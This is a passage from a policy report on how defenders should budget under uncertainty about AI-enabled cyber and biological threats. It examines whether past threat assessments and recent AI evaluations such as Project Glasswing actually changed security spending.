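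5. Search the wider set of possibilities for cases where the recommended plan fails, and use them to improve it.

Robalino and Lempert also calculated which probabilities would favour each policy. This can be easier to use than a single forecast. The public health agency, for example, can ask its experts whether the chance of low uplift is above or below 31%, instead of asking them to estimate the chance itself. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applied RDM to a military budget to decide which mix of munitions to buy.

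RDM studies often compare plans by regret, the difference between a plan's result and the best result available in the same scenario. A defender can then use minimax regret, which means choosing the plan whose largest regret is smallest. The agency's regrets, in billions of dollars a year, are:

| | Low uplift | Medium uplift | High uplift | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease surveillance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
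| Vaccine stockpile | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Neither | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Minimax regret favours surveillance without using any probabilities, but changing the list of scenarios or plans can affect its recommendation in strange ways. Suppose the agency adds a fourth scenario, in which an attacker releases a virus that spreads too fast for surveillance to help much. Surveillance is then worth $4 billion a year and the stockpile $40 billion. The largest regret for surveillance rises to $36 billion, so the rule now favours the stockpile, even if the chance of this scenario is one in a million. If nobody had thought to list the scenario, the rule would still favour surveillance.

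Adding a plan that the agency would never choose can also change the answer. Suppose the agency could buy a larger stockpile, with net benefits of −5, 3 and 7 in the original three scenarios. The largest regret for surveillance rises to 4, while the ordinary stockpile's stays at 3, so the agency should switch to the ordinary stockpile.

Many RDM researchers favour a looser rule, robust satisficing, which means choosing a plan that does well enough across a wide range of futures. A defender who follows it can neglect a rare threat that general preparedness can't cover, such as a virus that needs its own vaccine. Surveillance looks robust because it does well enough in all three original scenarios and makes a profit even in the fourth. But if the fourth had a 5% chance, the stockpile's advantage there would be worth $1.8 billion a year on average.

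Mogensen and Thorstad also worry that an analyst who calls a plan robust because it succeeds in 900 of 1,000 simulated futures seems to be implicitly treating those futures as equally likely. They think this concern may have an answer, but a defender should at least check whether the simulated futures include far too many of one kind.

Supporters of a defence also sometimes call it "no-regret" too readily. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports that some experts at a 2025 roundtable used the term for systems that detect problems early, because these reduce the harm from many threats. The same report says that BioWatch, a US programme to detect biological agents released in cities, lost people's trust through false alarms, often set off by naturally occurring microbes. Buying a detector that officials don't believe is a decision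 to regret, because the money could have bought something else.

### Using the rules for different parts of a budget

A defender can use different rules for different purchases. The hospital should buy patching now, and buy the backups if mock attacks with the newest models suggest that more than 3% of real attempts would succeed. The backups break even at 3%, so this threshold already accounts for their cost and the harm they would prevent, unlike a threshold based on an impressive capability.

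For the public health agency, surveillance looks like the better first purchase. Its average net benefit is $0.5 billion a year lower than the stockpile's, but that estimate depends on very uncertain probabilities, and surveillance returns more than it costs in every scenario. The agency should still consider separately the rare threats that surveillance wouldn't stop. If it put the probability of the fast-spreading virus at 5%, the stockpile would be the better choice.

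### What an evaluation report should contain

Defenders can use these rules only if testers publish more than an overall score. The table uses invented results to show what a useful report on an uplift study would contain.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Results by attack stage | Of 20 people using the model, 18 got into the network, 12 gained administrator rights and 6 encrypted the files |
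| Comparison without AI | Of 20 people with ordinary tools, 1 encrypted the files |
| Type of attacker helped | Novices who can install software but have never broken into a network |
| Cost per success | $150 of computing per attempt, or $500 per success |
| Uncertainty | A success rate of 30% with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 54% |
| When other models will catch up | Open-weight models will probably match this result in 4 to 7 months |

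An agency with a threshold mainly needs to know how likely the true result is to fall on the other side of it from the measured one. The example looks like a sixfold uplift, but if AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 9% of the time. The hospital wouldn't act if the agreed trigger is a statistically significant uplift, but it would if the trigger is that testers can't rule out a doubling.

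Calculating an expected loss requires nearly everything in the table. Models can rank differently by cost per success than by cost per attempt. A model that costs $100 per attempt and succeeds 10% of the time costs $1,000 per success, while one that costs $400 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time costs $500 per success. The type of attacker matters because the number of novices who might try an attack is very different from the number of professional criminals who might.

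A robust choice depends more on the ends of the range than on the middle. The hospital would check whether a control is worth buying both if the true success rate is 12% and if it is 54%. The results by stage would show whether the control acts on a stage of the attack that every intruder has to pass.

The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers often test models before adding safeguards, after adding them, and shortly before release. A report should state which of these stages it covers, because a hospital worried about open-weight models needs the result without safeguards. Developers also give models different tools and instructions during tests, which makes their results hard to compare.

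It is easy to overlook the date of an evaluation result. A participant at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable pointed out that research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and used models created in 2022. An old result can still be useful if the report estimates when cheaper or open-weight models will match it, because that gives defenders a deadline.

### The interval before capabilities spread

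When a developer restricts access to a dangerous new model, defenders gain some time before attackers can get something equally capable. The National Academies consultation concludes that controlled access, export controls on hardware and limits on distribution may give defenders time but are unlikely to last. It expects long-term security to depend more on resilience. According to the consultation, defenders need the time because attackers can use AI to search for flaws in fewer steps, while patching and responding to alarms often require several teams to coordinate and avoid breaking anything.

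A defence with a long lead time has to start before the dangerous model exists. Suppose a hospital needs 18 months to replace its old servers. The servers would be at serious risk from models that can complete attacks taking a human expert 60 hours. If open-weight models follow the best closed ones by six months, the hospital must begin 12 months before any closed model reaches 60 hours. If the length of attack that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, the hospital should start when the best closed models reach about 10 hours. At AISI's slower estimate of a doubling every 8 months, the threshold would be about 21 hours. Even 10 hours may be too late, because some attackers already buy illegally resold access to closed models.

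Defenders can at least partly roll out patches and multi-factor authentication in six months. Vaccine stockpiles usually take longer, which is a good reason to fund the slow preparations first. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) warns that even hardened safeguards on commercial models aren't sufficient, because attackers can use open models instead. The commission's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) calls for investment in AI-enabled disease surveillance, diagnostics and medical countermeasures.

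In August, RAND published nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks, from controlling access to sensitive biological data to detecting misuse. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) quotes the lead author, Steph Guerra: "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". RAND also treats public health preparedness as a deterrent, because an attacker has less reason to release a virus that a country can contain quickly.

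Defenders could also use the interval to improve how they track attacks. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* warns that AI companies' usage logs, currently the clearest evidence of how attackers use AI, will become less informative as attackers move to open-weight models, which they can run themselves. It proposes that governments and foundations fund forensic tools that can recognise AI involvement from what an attacker leaves behind, and honeypots, which are decoy systems that let researchers study the attackers they attract. For now, researchers can check such tools by using company logs to confirm which attacks used AI, but checking them will be much harder once those attackers have switched to open-weight models.

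## Did earlier threat assessments change security spending?

The rules in the previous section matter only if someone with a budget acts on an assessment. Governments commissioned threat assessments long before anyone tested AI models for dangerous capabilities, and in some cases we can check whether they then spent accordingly.

### A test for influence

An official can cite an assessment to justify something the agency was going to buy anyway. An attack can also prompt both an assessment and new spending, which makes it look as if the assessment caused the spending. To count as influential, an assessment should meet three conditions:

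1. A document recording the decision cites the assessment, or a law makes the decision depend on it.
2. The assessment came before the decision.
3. There is a plausible account of what the defender would have spent otherwise, and it differs from what the defender did spend.

The third condition is the hardest to check, because nobody can observe what the budget would have been without the assessment. It also limits how much spending can be attributed to an assessment. If an agency planned to spend $100 million and spent $120 million after reading an assessment, the assessment added at most $20 million, even if the budget cites it many times. An assessment can also change what a defender buys, or when, without changing the total, and some are useful because they stop a purchase.

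### Project BioShield

After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the US government wanted vaccines and drugs that companies had little reason to develop, because there were almost no other buyers. Under the Project BioShield Act of 2004, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) can agree to buy a product years before it is ready. The Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* explains that HHS can use these contracts only against chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agents that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has formally declared a "material threat" to the country.

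*National Preparedness* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how declaring a material threat leads the government to buy medicines or vaccines. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) first writes a material threat assessment, which estimates how many people a plausible but severe attack with a given agent would expose. If DHS then declares the agent a material threat, the Department of Health and Human Services models how many of those people would fall ill or die and decides which medicines or vaccines the country needs. DHS had written 17 material threat assessments by 2011.

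Congress provided $5.593 billion for the first ten years, and HHS committed $3.309 billion of it to products against anthrax, smallpox, botulinum toxin, radiation and nerve agents. More than three-quarters of the committed money went to products against anthrax and smallpox. The first contract, worth $879 million, was for a new anthrax vaccine. HHS cancelled it in 2006 after the company missed a milestone, and lost only about $2 million because most of the payment depended on delivery.

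This case meets the first condition, since the law required a declaration before HHS could sign a contract. The declarations can't explain the size of the fund, though. Congress appropriated the money in autumn 2003, months before it passed the law requiring declarations, according to HHS's *Project BioShield Annual Report to Congress*.

It is also unclear how much the declarations changed what HHS bought. The Congressional Research Service notes that HHS could have paid for some of the products from other funds, such as the yearly budget for the national stockpile. HHS committed $50 million from the BioShield fund to the maker of the botulinum antitoxin before the Act passed, so at least one of these purchases began before the legal condition applied.

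Once DHS declared something a material threat, HHS could use the BioShield fund to buy defences against it, but didn't have to. By 2014 the list of material threats had 14 entries, and BioShield had bought nothing aimed at nine of them, including plague and Ebola. The assessments therefore mainly limited which threats the fund could cover, and had much less effect on how HHS divided the money among them.

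BioShield is also a real example of the reserve suggested in the previous section, with money set aside and the conditions for releasing it written into law. Congress took back or redirected $2.291 billion, about two-fifths of the total. Most of that paid for earlier-stage development of similar products, but $137 million went to pandemic influenza and $304 million to basic research. The conditions bound HHS but didn't prevent a later Congress from moving the money.

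The declarations also did not expire when the evidence behind them became old. A bill introduced in 2014 would have made DHS check whether the agents on its list were still material threats. An AI capability threshold written into law would need similar but much more frequent reviews.

### The terrorism risk assessments

DHS also writes terrorism risk assessments, including the bioterrorism assessment that the National Research Council criticised in 2008. These assessments compare many agents by the likelihood and consequences of an attack, so they should be more useful for dividing a budget than separate declarations. However, no law made purchases depend on them.

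GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012) examined how DHS had used its assessments since 2004. The department had spent at least $70 million on more than 20 of them. That count probably includes the material threat assessments, because GAO had counted 17 of those and seven terrorism risk assessments the year before. GAO reviewed all 12 relevant plans for responding to an attack and seven examples of capabilities such as detectors.

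| How DHS used the assessments | Response plans | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 2 | 1 |
| Indirectly or in part, according to officials | 7 | 5 |
| Not at all | 3 | 1 |

The middle row is weak evidence because officials couldn't document the assessments' influence on any of the seven plans or on three of the five capabilities. For two of the three plans in the last row, officials told GAO they didn't know the assessments existed. The National Research Council's criticism might have given some officials a reason to ignore the results, but it can't explain why others didn't know about the assessments.

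The BioWatch detection programme was the only capability that DHS tied directly to an assessment. DHS used its bioterrorism assessment to confirm that BioWatch could generally detect the agents that posed the greatest risk. This fails the third condition, because DHS already had the detectors and kept them. The check could still have been worth its cost, because DHS would have had a good reason to change the programme if BioWatch had been found to miss those agents.

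A much larger decision was whether to buy the next generation of BioWatch. GAO reported that DHS had spent $104 million on it and would need about $5.7 billion more through 2027. It recommended that DHS reconsider the need for the system and the alternatives before proceeding. DHS agreed with the recommendation but not with the timing. An assessment that helped settle whether to buy the system could have repaid the whole $70 million many times over.

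GAO attributed the uneven use of the assessments partly to a lack of written guidance on when and how officials should consider them. The people who would use the results also had little part in producing the first assessment, the 2006 one on bioterrorism. HHS officials told GAO that DHS asked for their comments only after drafting it. DHS later set up working groups that let other departments give input earlier.

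DHS accepted GAO's recommendation to write procedures, but in April 2016 its officials said they had put the work on hold indefinitely. GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented. By then DHS was working on a tool to estimate how much terrorism risk each of 102 programmes could remove. Those estimates would be close to what a defender needs to divide a budget, but the tool was still at an early stage ten years after the first bioterrorism assessment.

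### Missile defences for airliners

In late 2002 terrorists fired shoulder-launched missiles at an Israeli airliner leaving Mombasa, Kenya. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2004) describes the attack as the first of its kind on a commercial aircraft outside a combat zone. Members of Congress soon introduced bills that would have required missile defences on US airliners.

RAND's *Protecting Commercial Aviation Against the Shoulder-Fired Missile Threat* (2005) examined whether to equip airliners with lasers that confuse heat-seeking missiles. According to *Homeland Security*, a briefing for Congress by Bolkcom and Elias (2006), RAND estimated that buying and installing the systems on 6,800 passenger jets would cost about $11 billion. Running them would cost another $2.1 billion a year, bringing the total to about $32 billion over ten years. The RAND report's summary recommends postponing a decision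 to install the systems, because their cost and effectiveness were so uncertain, and developing them as fast as possible in the meantime.

The government did roughly that. DHS paid two defence companies to adapt military systems and test them on airliners. Congress provided $60 million for the programme in 2004, $61 million in 2005 and $110 million in 2006. Magnuson's *Shot down* puts the total at $270 million over six years, less than 1% of RAND's estimate of the ten-year cost of equipping the fleet.

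The tests addressed the uncertainties that RAND had identified. *Counter-MANPADS Programs* (Rediess 2008), a presentation by the DHS official in charge, reported that engineers had fired 29 missiles at equipment imitating the heat of a Boeing 747. Both systems could protect an airliner, with some limitations, but they were still far too unreliable to be cost-effective. Military versions ran for 300 to 400 hours between failures, while DHS wanted 3,000. If each of the 6,800 jets flew 3,000 hours a year, the fleet would need about 58,000 repairs a year with a system that failed every 350 hours, compared with 6,800 at the DHS target.

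DHS hadn't decided to deploy either system by then, and the government requested no more money in its 2010 budget. Airlines also said they couldn't afford to buy and maintain the equipment.

The RAND case does not meet the test, so it would be wrong to credit RAND with saving the country $11 billion. Bolkcom and Elias cite RAND's figures, but their briefing informed Congress and didn't record a decision. The timing is a bigger problem, because by the time RAND's study came out in 2005, DHS was already doing most of what it recommended. DHS had sent Congress its plan for a development programme in May 2003 and awarded the first contracts in January 2004. The bills requiring missile defences belonged to a Congress that ended in January 2005, so the study can hardly have stopped them.

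RAND's figures may have made it harder to revive the idea, but DHS's own tests are a more convincing explanation for the final decision because they addressed reliability directly. The lack of another attack probably also reduced the pressure to act.

The programme also shows that an evaluation can answer too narrow a question. According to Magnuson, a congressional staff member told an industry conference that DHS had started from the military system instead of asking for ways to stop someone shooting down an airliner. Jim Tuttle, head of the DHS explosives division, replied that Congress had asked for something soon, and that defending the area around airports would take ten times the money and five times as long. Either way, DHS learned a lot about one defence from $270 million of testing, but little about whether another would have been better value.

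### Pandemic planning in Britain

Before Covid-19, the UK's National Risk Register, a public list of major emergencies, included pandemic influenza. In 2016 the government rehearsed its response in Exercise Cygnus. The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths* quotes the exercise's conclusion that the country's capacity was "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

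The warning from Cygnus came more than three years before Covid-19, so there was time to act on at least some of it. According to The Independent, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Resilience and preparedness (Module 1) Report* (2024) found that the government hadn't learned the lessons of Cygnus.

Acting on the warning might not have been enough. Serjeants' Inn's *The Covid Inquiry has published its first in a series of reports* (2024), a summary by a barristers' chambers, reports that the UK had prepared only for influenza, the wrong pandemic. Planners had also concentrated on coping with a pandemic's effects and had not considered suppressing it. More hospital capacity would have helped with either disease, but a larger stock of influenza drugs wouldn't have treated Covid-19. An AI evaluation could similarly mislead a defender if it tested thoroughly for help with one virus but didn't cover others.

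These findings concern plans and don't show how much the government would have spent if it had taken Cygnus seriously, so the case can't be compared with the other cases on spending. It is still good evidence that officials can receive a clear warning and fail to act on much of it.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry tried to make its own advice harder to ignore. It made ten recommendations and, according to its later update, gave the UK and devolved governments six months to respond. The UK government has since promised to monitor whether it carries out the commitments in its response.

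### The catalogue of exploited flaws

The clearest example of evidence leading to action comes from computer security. On 3 November 2021, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2021) announced a catalogue of software flaws that attackers were already using and ordered federal civilian agencies to fix each one by a deadline.

CISA's order *BOD 22-01* requires reliable evidence that attackers are actively exploiting a flaw before CISA adds it to the catalogue, so severity alone isn't enough. ITPro's *CISA gives civilian agencies two weeks to patch recent security exploits* (2021) reports that the first deadlines were two weeks for flaws catalogued publicly in 2021 and six months for older ones. Agencies also had 60 days to review their own procedures for fixing flaws.

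Each order of this kind goes to the head of an agency (CISA, 2022), so it is clear who has to answer for a missed deadline. The orders don't cover national security systems or certain systems run by the military and intelligence agencies.

The catalogue easily meets the first two conditions of the test. CISA lists a flaw when it has evidence that attackers have exploited it, and sets agencies a deadline to fix it. The third condition is less certain, because agencies would have fixed many of these flaws anyway. An earlier order, which stayed in force, required them to fix serious flaws that CISA's scans found on internet-connected systems. The catalogue mainly added guidance on which flaws to fix first, based on what attackers were exploiting.

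The order in which staff fix security flaws can matter a great deal even if the budget doesn't change. Suppose an agency has 1,000 unpatched flaws, attackers are using 20 of them, and staff can fix 100 a month. If the staff work in random order, those 20 will stay open for about five months on average. If they start with those 20, they will fix them all in about six days.

Agencies may have missed the deadline, and even if they patched faster after 2021, the order may not have been the cause. News of an attack encourages everyone to patch, including companies the order doesn't cover. A fair measurement would compare how quickly federal agencies and similar private organisations fixed the same flaws, both before and after the order. The difference between the two groups' improvements would be a reasonable estimate of the order's effect.

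The catalogue also has a weakness as a model for AI evaluations. CISA waits for evidence that attackers are using a flaw before listing it. That evidence is persuasive, but by then somebody has probably already been attacked. A capability evaluation can come earlier, but the people who have to pay for a response may be more likely to doubt it.

### What made the difference?

The table compares the four cases with documented sums or deadlines.

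| | Legal link | Clear owner | Specific remedy | Recent attack | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioShield declarations | Yes | HHS | Partly: DHS named the threat and HHS chose the product | Anthrax, 2001 | On which threats the fund could cover |
| Terrorism risk assessments | No | No | No | Anthrax, 2001 | On a few plans |
| RAND's airliner study | No | Divided between DHS and the airlines | Yes: postpone installation and keep developing | Mombasa, 2002 | Not shown |
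| Catalogue of exploited flaws | Yes | The head of each agency | Yes: fix this flaw | Yes, by definition | On deadlines, with the effect on speed uncertain |

A recent attack seems more likely to release money than to make anyone read a threat assessment before spending it. Both kinds of DHS assessment came after the anthrax attacks, but officials had to use one kind and could overlook the other. The Mombasa attack quickly led to a test programme, but the programme ended without any airline having to install anything.

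The pressure to spend after an attack also fades. BioShield received $255 million for 2014, less than half of the yearly average that Congress had planned in 2003. The Congressional Research Service suggested that lawmakers might cut the programme further because nobody had carried out such an attack in the US since 2001. The absence of attacks would be a poor reason for cuts if the threat hadn't changed, but it makes a budget hard to defend.

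Recommending a specific remedy isn't enough either. RAND did so, and there is little sign that it changed the outcome. Still, it is easier to check whether an agency has fixed a named flaw than whether it has taken a ranking of biological agents into account. DHS officials said the assessments had "indirectly" informed their plans, and GAO had no way to tell whether they were right.

The legal link looks the most important. The best evidence is the contrast between the two kinds of assessment that DHS wrote in the same years and about many of the same agents. HHS couldn't use the BioShield fund without a declaration, while officials writing response plans could ignore the risk assessments without breaking any rule. But the assessments also had different readers and covered different questions, so the law may not explain the whole contrast.

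A legal link also tends to make someone responsible for acting on an assessment. The law or order did this in both cases that had such a link, so we can't tell from these cases whether a responsible person without legal backing would have been enough. Putting GAO's proposed guidance into practice at DHS would have been a useful test, because it would have required officials to consider the assessments without tying any money to them.

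The cost of acting may matter as much as any of the four conditions. Fixing a flaw usually takes some staff time and causes a little disruption, while protecting the airliners would have cost $11 billion before the first year's maintenance. Who pays also matters. HHS bought medicines with money Congress had already provided, but the airlines would have had to pay at least part of the cost of missile defences themselves.

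Five selected cases can't establish that assessments caused changes in spending. These cases are well known partly because something went very right or wrong, and an assessment that shifted only a few million dollars would be much harder to find. The four conditions in the table have 16 possible combinations, and four cases can cover at most four of them. Causation may also run the other way. Congress had already provided the BioShield money when it wrote the legal condition, so the law may be better evidence that lawmakers wanted to spend on these threats than that assessments persuaded them to.

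A stronger study would first list every threat assessment an agency produced over some period, then check what happened to the budget. GAO did something similar when it examined all 12 response plans, including the two whose planners hadn't heard of the assessments. If it had asked DHS for examples of assessments that had influenced a plan, it would probably have missed those two.

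## Have AI evaluations changed what defenders do and fund?

In 2025 and 2026, companies and governments responded to AI test results by spending money, giving defenders access to AI models, making rules and issuing statements. Statements are easy to make, so they are weak evidence that a test changed anyone's priorities. Spending is stronger evidence if the spender cited the result, acted after it, and would otherwise have spent differently, which are the same three conditions applied earlier to threat assessments.

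### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders instead of releasing it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software (software whose code anyone can read and reuse). More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

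Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million in cash. Of the cash, $2.5 million went to two open-source security programmes run through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The credits can be used to search for flaws or draft fixes, but they don't pay volunteers to check the results.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would get access. They are based in over 15 countries and include suppliers of power, water and healthcare. For most of the new partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In October it moved existing members into a programme with three levels of access for vetted security professionals.

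Glasswing meets the first two conditions for influence. Anthropic wrote that it formed the project because of capabilities it had observed in the model, and the spending came afterwards. It is less clear whether Glasswing meets the third condition, because AI companies were already paying for similar work. When Claude Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's latest model, AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, announced that it, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI would give $12.5 million to the same two Linux Foundation programmes. AWS cited Opus 4.6's discovery of more than 500 serious flaws.

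If five companies split the $12.5 million equally, each gave $2.5 million, exactly what Anthropic later listed as its Glasswing donation to those programmes. If that is the same money, more than half of the $4 million was unrelated to Mythos Preview. The credits and the restricted access are much more likely to have resulted from it.

### How many flaws did maintainers fix?

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, made the best-known count of Glasswing's results. He found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the people who maintain open-source projects.

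The figure of 217 is probably too low. Anthropic (2026) counted 629 reported flaws on its dashboard for the same date for which maintainers had released a fix, whether or not they had replied to the report. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two figures and found that VulnCheck had counted only the ledger entries with the status "fixed". Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 202 such entries in September, when the dashboard showed 421 fixes. Over two months, the ledger count rose by 15 while the dashboard count rose by 208, so the ledger's labels seem to lag well behind the repairs.

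Even by Anthropic's figures, reports are arriving much faster than fixes. The table uses the dashboard's figures from May and November. Openwall (2026) quoted most of the May figures on a security mailing list.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

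Over those 23 weeks, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers fixed about 23 a week. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear November's backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more.

Some reports in the backlog need no fix. Of the 5,087, Anthropic sent 3,225 directly to maintainers, without the independent check it arranges for the others. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine.

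The 94.2% validity rate on Anthropic's dashboard covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms had reviewed, and it counts duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix as valid. A high rate among those findings is therefore compatible with a low one at curl, a single project that may not be typical.

The public figures also leave out repairs that partners make to their own software, as Cornelißen points out, so they can't measure Glasswing's total benefit. Dividing the $104 million by 629 gives a bad estimate of the cost per fix (about $165,000), because much of the credit was for partners' own systems and Anthropic promised "up to" $100 million without saying how much the partners had used.

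The partners' results may be considerably better. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026) reported that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox while testing the model. By the same date, the maintainers of 281 open-source projects had together fixed 97 of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. Mozilla had its own engineers working on its own code, while many of the other projects rely on volunteers.

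### When finding more flaws is wasteful

Finding a software flaw makes users safer only after someone checks that it is real, writes a fix and releases it, and every organisation using the software installs that fix. The slowest stage limits the whole process. In October, Anthropic reported in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had too few people to review more than about 6,000 of them.

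Suppose a volunteer has 20 hours a week for security reports. Fixing a real flaw takes six hours, and rejecting a false report takes two. If half of the reports are real, each fix takes eight hours, including the time spent rejecting one false report, so the volunteer fixes 2.5 flaws a week. Sending twice as many reports of the same quality doesn't change that number. If someone else removes the false reports first, the volunteer can fix 3.3 a week. But if extra searching lowers the share of real reports to one in five, the volunteer can fix only 1.4, and the searching has made the software less safe.

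Something like this seems to be happening. In May Anthropic said that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. Its new scanner, which projects can join for free, lets maintainers request scans and sort the findings themselves. This removes the bottleneck at Anthropic but moves the checking to maintainers, who may have even less time for it. Cornelißen says that since 26 October curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public issues, because it was receiving so many.

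More searching can still be worthwhile if it finds worse flaws than those already waiting to be fixed, because maintainers seem to fix serious flaws first. By 22 May they had fixed 75 of the 530 reported flaws rated high or critical (14%), but only 22 of the other 1,066 (2%).

This works only if the severity ratings are reliable. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave that rating to 51.3%. When nearly every flaw is rated high or critical, maintainers have to read through them all to find the worst.

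Leaving a known flaw unfixed is also risky, because attackers with a similar model may find it too. By November the ledger had about 1,650 duplicates. Some may be flaws that other people found independently, which would suggest that attackers could do the same. Others may just be flaws that Anthropic's own models found twice.

### Who is paying for repairs?

Funders have noticed the problem. Google said in *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* that the joint $12.5 million should move security beyond finding flaws to deploying fixes. In June, the Linux Foundation launched Akrites, a shared effort to coordinate repairs to critical open-source software. The head of Endor Labs, a founding member of Akrites, said that maintainers had fixed fewer than 5% of the thousands of confirmed flaws found in recent months. Endor Labs sells security software, but its figure is close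 to the 6% that Anthropic's dashboard implied in May.

Anthropic also shifted some of its own support. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for groups that patch open-source projects, automate that work or make projects resistant to whole classes of attack. The fund again consists of credits, which help a team that has engineers and needs computing, but a project with a single volunteer mostly needs another person.

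Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes an approach that does supply people. With OpenAI's backing, the security firm's engineers sort through AI models' findings and write fixes with the maintainers. In the first week, they proposed 64 code changes and filed 51 problem reports across 19 projects. Proposed changes aren't yet fixes, and the first week may have covered the easiest work.

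If AI could write good patches by itself, the shortage of people would matter less. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested this in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* by asking ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious, complicated flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing how the software behaved. Both models had a low success rate. Some patches passed the tests without removing the underlying cause, and others quietly changed the program's behaviour.

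Results on six difficult flaws can't show how well AI fixes ordinary ones. Anthropic reports that business customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own code. But that count doesn't show how many of the patches would pass Mierczuk and colleagues' stricter test. A funder should probably pay for skilled reviewers along with the AI tools, at least until somebody tests newer models on a broader set of flaws.

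### Warnings and rules from governments

Governments mostly responded with statements and rules. According to Martin, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in June that the most advanced AI could transform cyber operations within months rather than years. The warning gave organisations a reason to hurry but didn't include funding.

A US executive order of 2 June also called for a 30-day review of new frontier models before release, according to *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS supports the review and cites Mythos and GPT-5.5 as reasons for urgency. It also asks Congress to pay for repairs at open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities. A review can give defenders time, but a water company without security staff may not be able to do much with an extra 30 days.

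In November GAO published a broader assessment, *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), which lists 16 policy options, such as sharing more information about threats, expanding AI testing environments and checking whether AI security tools are worth buying. GAO calls the list a menu of alternatives, so it isn't a recommendation to spend on any one of them. Like the National Academies consultation, GAO found no widely accepted criteria for evaluating AI's cyber abilities, so an agency that wanted to tie its budget to an AI test would first have to choose a test and defend that choice.

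Britain has the closest link between a testing body and official advice. After publishing tests of AI agents on realistic attacks, AISI wrote guidance with the NCSC on using AI for defence. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes the guidance, which covers making systems harder to attack, detecting intruders and automating the response.

The NCSC is also building Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. But Dave Chismon, one of its chief technology officers, warned in September that defenders can't yet rely on such agents. According to Martin, Chismon argues that an attacker's AI gets a clear signal when an attack works, while a defender often can't tell whether a change has helped. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, but a bad patch can shut down the network it was meant to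 protect. Chismon therefore advises starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising intelligence for human analysts. An AI model that doubles attackers' productivity may not do the same for a defender's staff.

### NATO's tenfold rise

The largest reported increase in spending is NATO's, covered in *NATO cyberdefense spending rises tenfold as AI threats grow, official says* (DiMolfetta and Konkel, 2026). The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports in *НАТО залучає OpenAI та Microsoft на тлі кіберзагроз* (2026) that annual spending rose from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, but gives no start or end year.

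The official, Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, said that attackers might once have taken years to exploit a newly found flaw, and that AI could cut this to hours or even minutes. But InternetUA doesn't mention any AI evaluation, and gives hostile activity by Russia, China, North Korea and Iran as one reason for the spending.

NATO members were also spending more on defence generally. NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) shows that core defence spending by European members and Canada rose by nearly 20% in 2025, before Mythos Preview existed. At that rate, spending would take more than 12 years to rise tenfold, so cyber defence probably got special priority or started from a very low base. Either could have happened without an AI test. On this evidence, the tenfold rise does not meet the first condition for influence, and nobody can check the second without dates.

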